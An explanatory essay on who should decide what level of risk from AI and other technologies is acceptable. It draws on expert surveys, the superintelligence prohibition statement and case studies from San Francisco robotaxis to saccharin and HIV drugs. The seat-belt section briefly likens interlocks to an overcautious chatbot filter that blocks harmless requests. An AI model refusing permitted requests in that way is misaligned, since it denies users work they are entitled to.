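Developers have the most information about their systems and can act faster than a legislature, but Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that companies should not decide alone what is "safe enough". They point to Google's report in early 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google had decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set such thresholds, as independent institutions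 do for food and medicines. Industry initiatives funded mainly by the leading developers would not count as independent.

Developers' knowledge is a reason to make them hand over evidence, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger other people should accept. Until a regulator sets a limit, developers still have to use their own, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

### Combining analysis with public debate

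*Understanding Risk* recommends that experts and the public work together from the start. The committee had to advise on how to translate scientific findings for decision-makers, but concluded that translation was not enough because scientists may have studied the wrong problem. It proposed combining analysis, which uses rigorous methods to answer factual questions, with deliberation, in which people exchange views, weigh evidence and try to persuade one another. Deliberation helps decide what to analyse, and the results inform further deliberation.

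A regulator of hiring tools could meet job applicants, employers and engineers before any tests. Applicants might point out that one tool can reject the same person again and again, and the engineers would then measure repeated rejections as well as the average error rate. If the regulator consulted applicants only after the tests, it might have to start again.

The National Academies suggest that agencies presume affected people will take part at every step, and ask only how to involve them. Some routine decisions would need very little participation. Groups without money or technical knowledge may need help with travel expenses and their own advisers, since otherwise the best-funded companies and campaigners will dominate the discussion.

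The committee acknowledged that deliberation can harden people's positions, and that those who gain from delay can keep asking for more deliberation. Politicians may also ignore the result, as California's governor did after a long and expensive project to rank environmental risks. Many case studies suggest that disputes over waste sites ease when the people affected help to make the decision, but the committee found little systematic knowledge of what works. Some bodies keep the public's trust with little public participation. The US agency that investigates air crashes relies mainly on experts from the organisations involved, and people accept its findings because it seems to do the job well.

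The model helps people make a better-informed decision, but it doesn't determine who makes the decision if they still disagree at the end.

### What AI experts prefer

Schuett and colleagues asked AI experts who should set thresholds for advanced AI. The survey took place in 2024, with help from staff at the OECD, and its results appeared in August 2025. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with these average scores:

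| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Survey respondents objected much more strongly to companies setting thresholds alone than to governments doing so. They also worried that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set. The statement expressing this concern had an average score of 1.54, the second highest of the survey's 98 statements.

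The experts rated input from the public at 0.66, below input from academic and research institutions (1.43), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04). Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute usefully. That concern is reasonable for choosing a test of hacking ability, but much less so for deciding how many wrongful rejections job applicants should have to tolerate.

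Participants were neutral (−0.02) about basing risk thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. The question was about revealed preferences, so their answers don't show what they thought of following opinion polls.

The survey is better evidence of what the specialists who answered it think than of what experts in general think. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's own network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Fewer than 130 answered the questions about who should set thresholds. Of those who gave their country, 61% were in the United States, Britain or France. Academics were the largest group, at 26%, so the high score for academic input partly reflects academics' support for their own involvement. Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea.

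Panels were popular, but their members can disagree just as a regulator and the public can. On a panel with five members each from companies, government and civil society, any two groups can outvote the third. Whoever chooses the members and the voting rule therefore has much of the power over the threshold.

### Two conditions for superintelligence

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) presents a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute that would give both scientists and the public a veto. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was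 Barack Obama's national security adviser. This mix suggests that Americans do not yet divide neatly by party on the subject.

If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still opposed it, the prohibition would continue. That is easy to defend if people understood the evidence and simply didn't want to live in a world run by machines. It is harder to defend if they were misinformed, because patients might die waiting for treatments the technology could have provided. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed the proposal, describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. His description fits the condition that scientists agree on safety much better than the condition that the public agrees, since the public could block even a perfectly safe system.

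The prohibition would also continue if the public wanted superintelligence but scientists had not agreed that it was safe. A patient may choose a dangerous treatment against doctors' advice, but a society that made a similar choice would impose the risk on everyone who voted against it, as well as on people in other countries and future generations. Public support is also weaker evidence of consent when nobody can tell voters what the risk is.

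Requiring approval from both scientists and the public makes sense for projects that could cause an irreversible disaster. Suppose each group would wrongly approve 10% of unsafe projects and wrongly reject 20% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve a project, only 1% of unsafe projects would go ahead, but 36% of safe ones would be rejected. That trade-off would be reasonable for superintelligence but too strict for a diagnostic tool that a hospital could switch off.

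The statement doesn't set a threshold, because "safely", like "proven safe" in the institute's poll, doesn't specify a probability. It also doesn't define how large a majority counts as strong, or which country's public has to agree. A government that adopted the proposal would have to settle these questions before a system was ready, because after that each side would prefer the definition that suited it.

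### Facts, values or trust?

Who should settle a dispute depends on its cause. A regulator can often find the cause by asking people what would change their minds. It could ask this, for example, if it wanted to approve the cancer-detection tool that misses 5% of tumours and most people objected.

If members of the public object because they think it misses 20%, the dispute is about facts. The regulator should publish the evidence and follow it, even if some people remain unconvinced. This is fair only if the experts have good evidence. When their estimates range from one in ten to one in 10,000, the evidence isn't strong enough to show which is right, and choosing which estimate to act on is partly a value judgement.

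If people accept the 5% but want every patient to have the right to see a doctor, the dispute is about values, and elected politicians should settle it. The regulator can tell those politicians how much longer patients would wait if everyone exercised that right.

If people suspect the company of hiding failures, explaining the statistics or holding a vote won't help much. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* explains that people are less afraid of a risk when they trust the process and the agencies meant to protect them. An outside test would help more, particularly if patients' groups helped choose the testers. *Understanding Risk* notes that people are more likely to accept an analysis when both sides have agreed on the technical consultants. Shutting critics out can make matters worse. The National Academies found that agencies sometimes lose trust when they wrongly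 limit participation.

The answer also depends on which side is stricter. When the public is stricter, most people lose only benefits they chose to give up, but a minority may need the system badly. A patient without a doctor has a strong complaint if healthy voters ban the only test available. When the regulator is stricter, as it might be over a companion chatbot, it matters who would get hurt. Adults who understand the risk should have a lot of freedom to take it, but majority support is a poor reason to expose children or bystanders to it. The public may also support a system because they underestimate its risks, since their forecasts of AI disasters are sometimes lower than experts' forecasts.

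National votes carry less authority when a risk crosses borders. If 60% of Americans voted to accept a small chance of human extinction in return for faster growth, they would be about 2.5% of the people exposed to it. Other countries would have good reason to seek a say through an international agreement. But if every country had a veto, one government could block a system that would benefit all the others, and if no country had one, developers could move to the most permissive country. A shared minimum standard, which each country could make stricter at home, would protect people abroad without forcing every society to accept the same risks.

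### Rules for a deadlock

Some disputes will last longer than a decision can wait, so the law needs a default. These are some of the options:

| Default | Where it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter side wins | Irreversible harm, or harm to people who have not consented | Opponents gain by prolonging the dispute |
| The regulator's decision stands | Factual disputes over reversible harm | Officials may override people's values |
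| The regulator gives permission that expires | Failures that show up early and do limited damage | People may come to depend on the system before anyone knows it is safe |
| The legislature must vote by a fixed date | Disputes over values | Legislators may follow the latest headline |

In a factual dispute, the break-even formula can help in choosing between the first two. Suppose a regulator thinks a system is safe, the public thinks it is dangerous, and past experience suggests that the regulator is right nine times out of ten. The regulator's decision should stand as long as the harm from a dangerous system would be less than nine times the benefit of a safe one. A diagnostic tool that a hospital can quickly withdraw may well meet this condition, but a model that might kill millions of people would not.

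Shrader-Frechette argued that when the evidence is uncertain, regulators should prefer mistakes that cost producers money to mistakes that endanger the public. This argument supports the stricter default for products such as a new entertainment app. It is less helpful when delaying a product also endangers people, as with a driverless car that is already safer than the average driver.

A deadline makes stalling less rewarding. For example, the law could give the regulator a year to publish its reasons and answer objections, and then give the legislature three months to vote. If the legislature didn't vote, a reversible system would get a two-year permit for a limited number of users, while a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe would stay prohibited. Before the permit ran out, the developer would have to show that the system had done as well as promised.

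Companies and campaigners would fight over which systems count as reversible, because that decision would often determine the outcome. Legislators should therefore write the categories into law before a particular product is waiting for approval, because fewer people will know at that stage which side the rule will favour.

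## How have such disagreements been settled in practice?

Governments have faced this kind of deadlock many times. Officials were more willing than many residents to accept robotaxis in San Francisco and genetically modified crops in Britain. Americans were more willing than their regulators to accept an artificial sweetener, driving without a seat belt and unproven HIV drugs.

### San Francisco's robotaxis

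In August 2023, Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise wanted to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses passenger services, had to decide whether to let them. The city could object but had no vote. Another state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), judges whether driverless cars are safe enough for the road.

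City officials objected in a motion filed just after the decision (San Francisco, 2023). The city counted more than 600 reports of driverless cars disrupting the streets. The fire department had logged nearly 60 cases of cars getting in its way, and Cruise cars had driven over at least two fire hoses. Rather than ban the cars, the city wanted to keep them out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour, let fleets grow in steps, and see performance data before any expansion.

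The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) explains why Cruise got its permit without these limits. The rules required a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan but set no threshold for past performance. The Commission called the city's incident reports "anecdotes". It also rejected an estimate that Cruise cars had more injury crashes than human drivers, partly because it was based on only about 790,000 miles. That criticism was fair, but so few miles couldn't show that Cruise was safe either. The outcome depended on the burden of proof, which in practice fell on the objectors.

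Some members of the public disagreed with the city. Cruise's application drew 39 supportive responses, including some from organisations of blind and disabled people, who stood to gain a lot from driverless cars. Mission Local (2023) reports that the commissioners heard six and a half hours of public comment before approving both companies. The vote was 3–1, and according to Mission Local, the dissenter, Genevieve Shiroma, wanted to wait until 1 November so that the companies could explain how they would stay out of emergency scenes.

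The next day, ten Cruise cars lost contact with their remote advisers and blocked three streets. Later that month a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the DMV halved the company's fleet. On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a hit-and-run driver had struck her, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

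The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the vote. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reports that the company had not disclosed full details of the crash. One crash is weak evidence about a failure rate, but a company that withholds facts about a crash casts doubt on the rest of its evidence. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

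Shiroma's delay would have lasted until after the suspension, but it might not have prevented the injury, because Cruise already had permission to give free driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A limit on the total number of cars would have been more likely to prevent it.

### Waymo after the vote

The same vote turned out much better for Waymo, whose crash record has been good. San Francisco challenged Waymo's permit in court and lost in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a law firm's summary, explains that the court would reverse the Commission only if "no reasonable person" could have reached its conclusions. Under this test, a regulator only has to make a defensible choice, which is much easier than making the best one. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the judges also found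 the city's crash estimate unreliable.

The city's main complaint, about blocked streets, persisted. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a power cut in December 2025, when 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Waymo reported that 96% of the stopped cars moved on without anyone having to fetch them, leaving up to 64 cases where someone did.

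*San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, July 2026) reported that the mayor wanted new state standards after Waymo cars added to gridlock on Independence Day. The city asked the state to require emergency plans and more data. A stalled car that delays an ambulance may never appear in crash statistics, so a threshold for crashes alone would miss this harm.

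California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026 was narrower than Cruise's suspension, so passengers kept most of the benefit. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the company also restricted its freeway driving in other markets.

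### New York and Massachusetts

Opponents of robotaxis have had more success in New York City. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's absence to opposition from the mayor, the taxi industry and unions. In July 2026 a research team at Hunter College reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, but withdrew the study after Waymo pointed out serious mistakes (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). The corrected version found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes. Sam Schwartz, who led the team, conceded that the record was "not as bad as we made it sound" but still saw problems.

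The Massachusetts government dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits the decision to labour leaders, including those of a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers.

Drivers have a legitimate interest in keeping their jobs, but better crash figures won't settle a dispute about jobs. A stricter safety threshold is a bad way to protect drivers, and a government could instead tax robotaxis to support those who lose work. Keeping robotaxis off the road would also mean more injuries, if the 62% figure holds for the journeys they would replace.

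### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It first paid for a public debate called "GM Nation?". An independent board ran the debate (FarmingUK, *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*). It included 675 public meetings and drew 36,557 feedback forms, according to a column in The Independent.

Participants were uneasy about GM crops and saw little reason to introduce them soon. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* reports that their attitudes hardened the more they engaged with the subject. Just Food reports that they wanted a delay until research could remove the risks or at least reduce them to "an acceptable level", which they did not define. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) lists other conditions, including more trials,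 firm regulation and benefits for society as well as producers.

People who go to meetings about GM crops may feel more strongly than people who stay at home, so independent evaluators commissioned a separate opinion survey. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) says that 36% of those surveyed opposed GM food. This suggests that the debate exaggerated the opposition, although the other 64% did not necessarily want the crops. An article reposted by the campaign site GMWatch reports an industry group's allegation that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the feedback forms, which the debate's chairman rejected.

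The Open University describes the debate on GM crops as both rushed and too late. Many participants suspected that ministers had already made up their minds, and the debate ended before the results of large farm trials came out. Another article on GMWatch quotes the environment minister's warning that the crops could severely affect wild birds, though GM maize had done well.

In March 2004 the government refused GM beet and oilseed rape and approved one type of maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic. The sceptics got almost everything they wanted, but the wildlife evidence and the cost of the conditions probably mattered at least as much as the debate. British farmers grew no GM crops commercially over the next two decades, so the country gained little experience to show whether its caution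 was justified.

### Saccharin and seat belts

In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin as a food additive after the sweetener caused bladder tumours in rats. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 law, prohibited any additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk or large the benefit. The FDA estimated that one diet drink a day might cause cancer in up to four in 10,000 people over a lifetime. If every American drank that much, there would be about 1,200 extra cases a year.

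Saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the US market when the FDA proposed banning it, and dieters and people with diabetes flooded Congress with complaints. Within months Congress blocked the ban for 18 months, required a warning label and ordered more research. It then kept extending the delay. Scientists eventually found that saccharin caused tumours in rats through a process that does not seem to occur in people. The FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

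Saccharin's defenders turned out to be right, but in 1977 they could not have known that the rat results did not apply to people. Their better argument was that the risk was small even on the FDA's figures. A risk of four in 10,000 over 70 years is about one in 175,000 a year. Even if every cancer were fatal, Britain's Health and Safety Executive would class this risk as tolerable, meaning that a benefit can justify it. Most of the people taking the risk had also chosen to do so.

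Congress overrode another regulator, with worse results. From the 1974 model year, most new American cars had an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Roadside observers found drivers wearing belts about twice as often in these cars as in the previous year's models. But a bag of groceries on the front seat could stop the car from starting, much as an overcautious chatbot filter blocks a harmless request. Drivers were furious, and in October 1974 Congress banned the regulator from requiring interlocks.

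Belt use stayed low for another decade, at around one driver in seven in the early 1980s. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear belts. Other states followed, and about nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear them. Many of the people who had objected to a machine that disabled their car later accepted a fine for not wearing a belt. Congress could have told the regulator to find a less annoying device, but it prohibited the requirement outright and so removed a safeguard that had been working.

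### Faster access to HIV drugs

In the late 1980s most people diagnosed with AIDS died within a few years, and the United States had only one approved drug against HIV. The FDA wanted thorough trials before it approved others. Patients thought this standard protected them from the wrong danger, since many would die before the trials ended. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters organised by the campaign group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters. Activists also studied the science and proposed changes to how researchers ran trials.

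The FDA gave way in stages. In 1989 it let patients who could not join a trial take an experimental drug called ddI while the trials continued. In 1992 it adopted rules for accelerated approval, which let a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood test. The company must then confirm that the drug helps patients, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the drug does not.

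This was a good case for letting the people affected relax the standard, because the patients got the benefit, bore most of the risk and had a terrible alternative. But not all of them wanted the lowest possible standard. In 1994 some activists asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, a new HIV drug, because patients also needed to know which drugs worked.

Confirmation can take a long time. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power to make companies start their confirmatory trials early.

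### Consulting the public about AI

Governments and companies have also used more careful methods than ordinary polls to ask the public about AI. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people hear evidence and make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, people give their views before and after they read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts. Anyone can respond to an open consultation.

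| Exercise | Who took part | Question | Result | Did a rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public input project, 2023–24 | About 1,000 US adults | What principles should a chatbot follow? | A list that overlapped with about half of Anthropic's own | Yes, Anthropic added a principle on accessibility for disabled people |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 randomly selected residents | What should the EU do about AI? | Support for AI with safeguards and public education | No direct change |
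| Taiwanese online assembly, 2024 | About 450 people, recruited by random text messages | How should society deal with deceptive AI content, such as fake advertisements? | Support for checking advertisers' identities | Yes, a law that year included such checks |
| Meta's deliberative poll, 2024 | Nearly 900 people in five countries | How should AI agents treat their users? | Support for agents that remember users, if users keep control | No law changed |
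| EU consultation on general-purpose models, 2024 | About 430 submissions, many from organisations | What should the code of practice contain? | Material for the first draft | Yes, it fed into the 2025 code |
| British consultation on AI and copyright, 2024–25 | More than 11,500 responses | May developers train on protected work unless its owner opts out? | 3% chose the government's preferred option | No immediate change in the law, but the government dropped its preference |

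Participants in these exercises were never asked to choose an acceptable probability of harm. The exercises therefore show that consultation can change a rule about AI, but not that it can produce such a threshold.

Taiwan's assembly had the clearest link to a law, though politicians already had good reasons to act against online fraud. The Belgian panel began after EU negotiators had agreed on the main content of the AI Act, so it had little chance of changing the law. It was useful for showing what people recommend once they have studied a subject, but with only 60 members it would make a poor opinion poll, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The British consultation had nearly 200 times as many participants as the Belgian panel, but they were self-selected, as in "GM Nation?".

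In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. The assembly would be representative of humanity and independent of AI companies and national governments. It would give a voice to people who bear the risk but have no vote in the countries where the leading developers are based. However, its independence from governments would make its decisions hard to enforce, unless several governments promised beforehand to put them into law.

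### When to ask and who can refuse

These cases are a small and biased sample. They are well known because people fought over them, and most are American. Permits that nobody protested attract less attention, whether they worked well or badly. The cases can show how a procedure succeeds or fails, but not how often.

People often get their say only after the important choice has been made. In San Francisco's case, the Commission decided in 2020 not to require any particular level of performance. The court that later heard the city's case pointed out that nobody, including the city, had challenged that decision. But in 2020 few residents had encountered a driverless car, let alone one blocking a fire engine. A regulator could address this problem by promising to reopen its rules on a fixed date or when a fleet reaches a certain size.

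Congress's treatment of saccharin is a better model for overriding a regulator than its treatment of interlocks. With saccharin, Congress put a time limit on the override, warned consumers and ordered research that could prove the decision wrong. Legislators who overrule an AI regulator could similarly grant a temporary permit and pay for independent tests.

Local vetoes are harder to judge. In September 2026 San Diego's council unanimously urged California to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). An earlier state bill for local control had failed. An industry leader quoted in Government Technology objected that companies might have had to follow different rules in neighbouring cities. As a compromise, the state could set the crash standard while cities control access to particular streets,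 for example during fires and festivals. Cities know more about where a stalled car would do most harm but have no special knowledge of how safely the cars drive.

Staged permission depends on somebody being able and willing to end it. The DMV stopped Cruise 22 days after a serious crash, while Makena stayed on sale for about four years after its failed trial, partly because it takes a large study to show that a drug doesn't work. The harm from an AI tool that slightly worsens doctors' decisions would also be hard to detect, so such a tool is a good candidate for a permit that expires. Even a quick regulator cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, so developers should have to meet a stricter standard before releasing a model for download.
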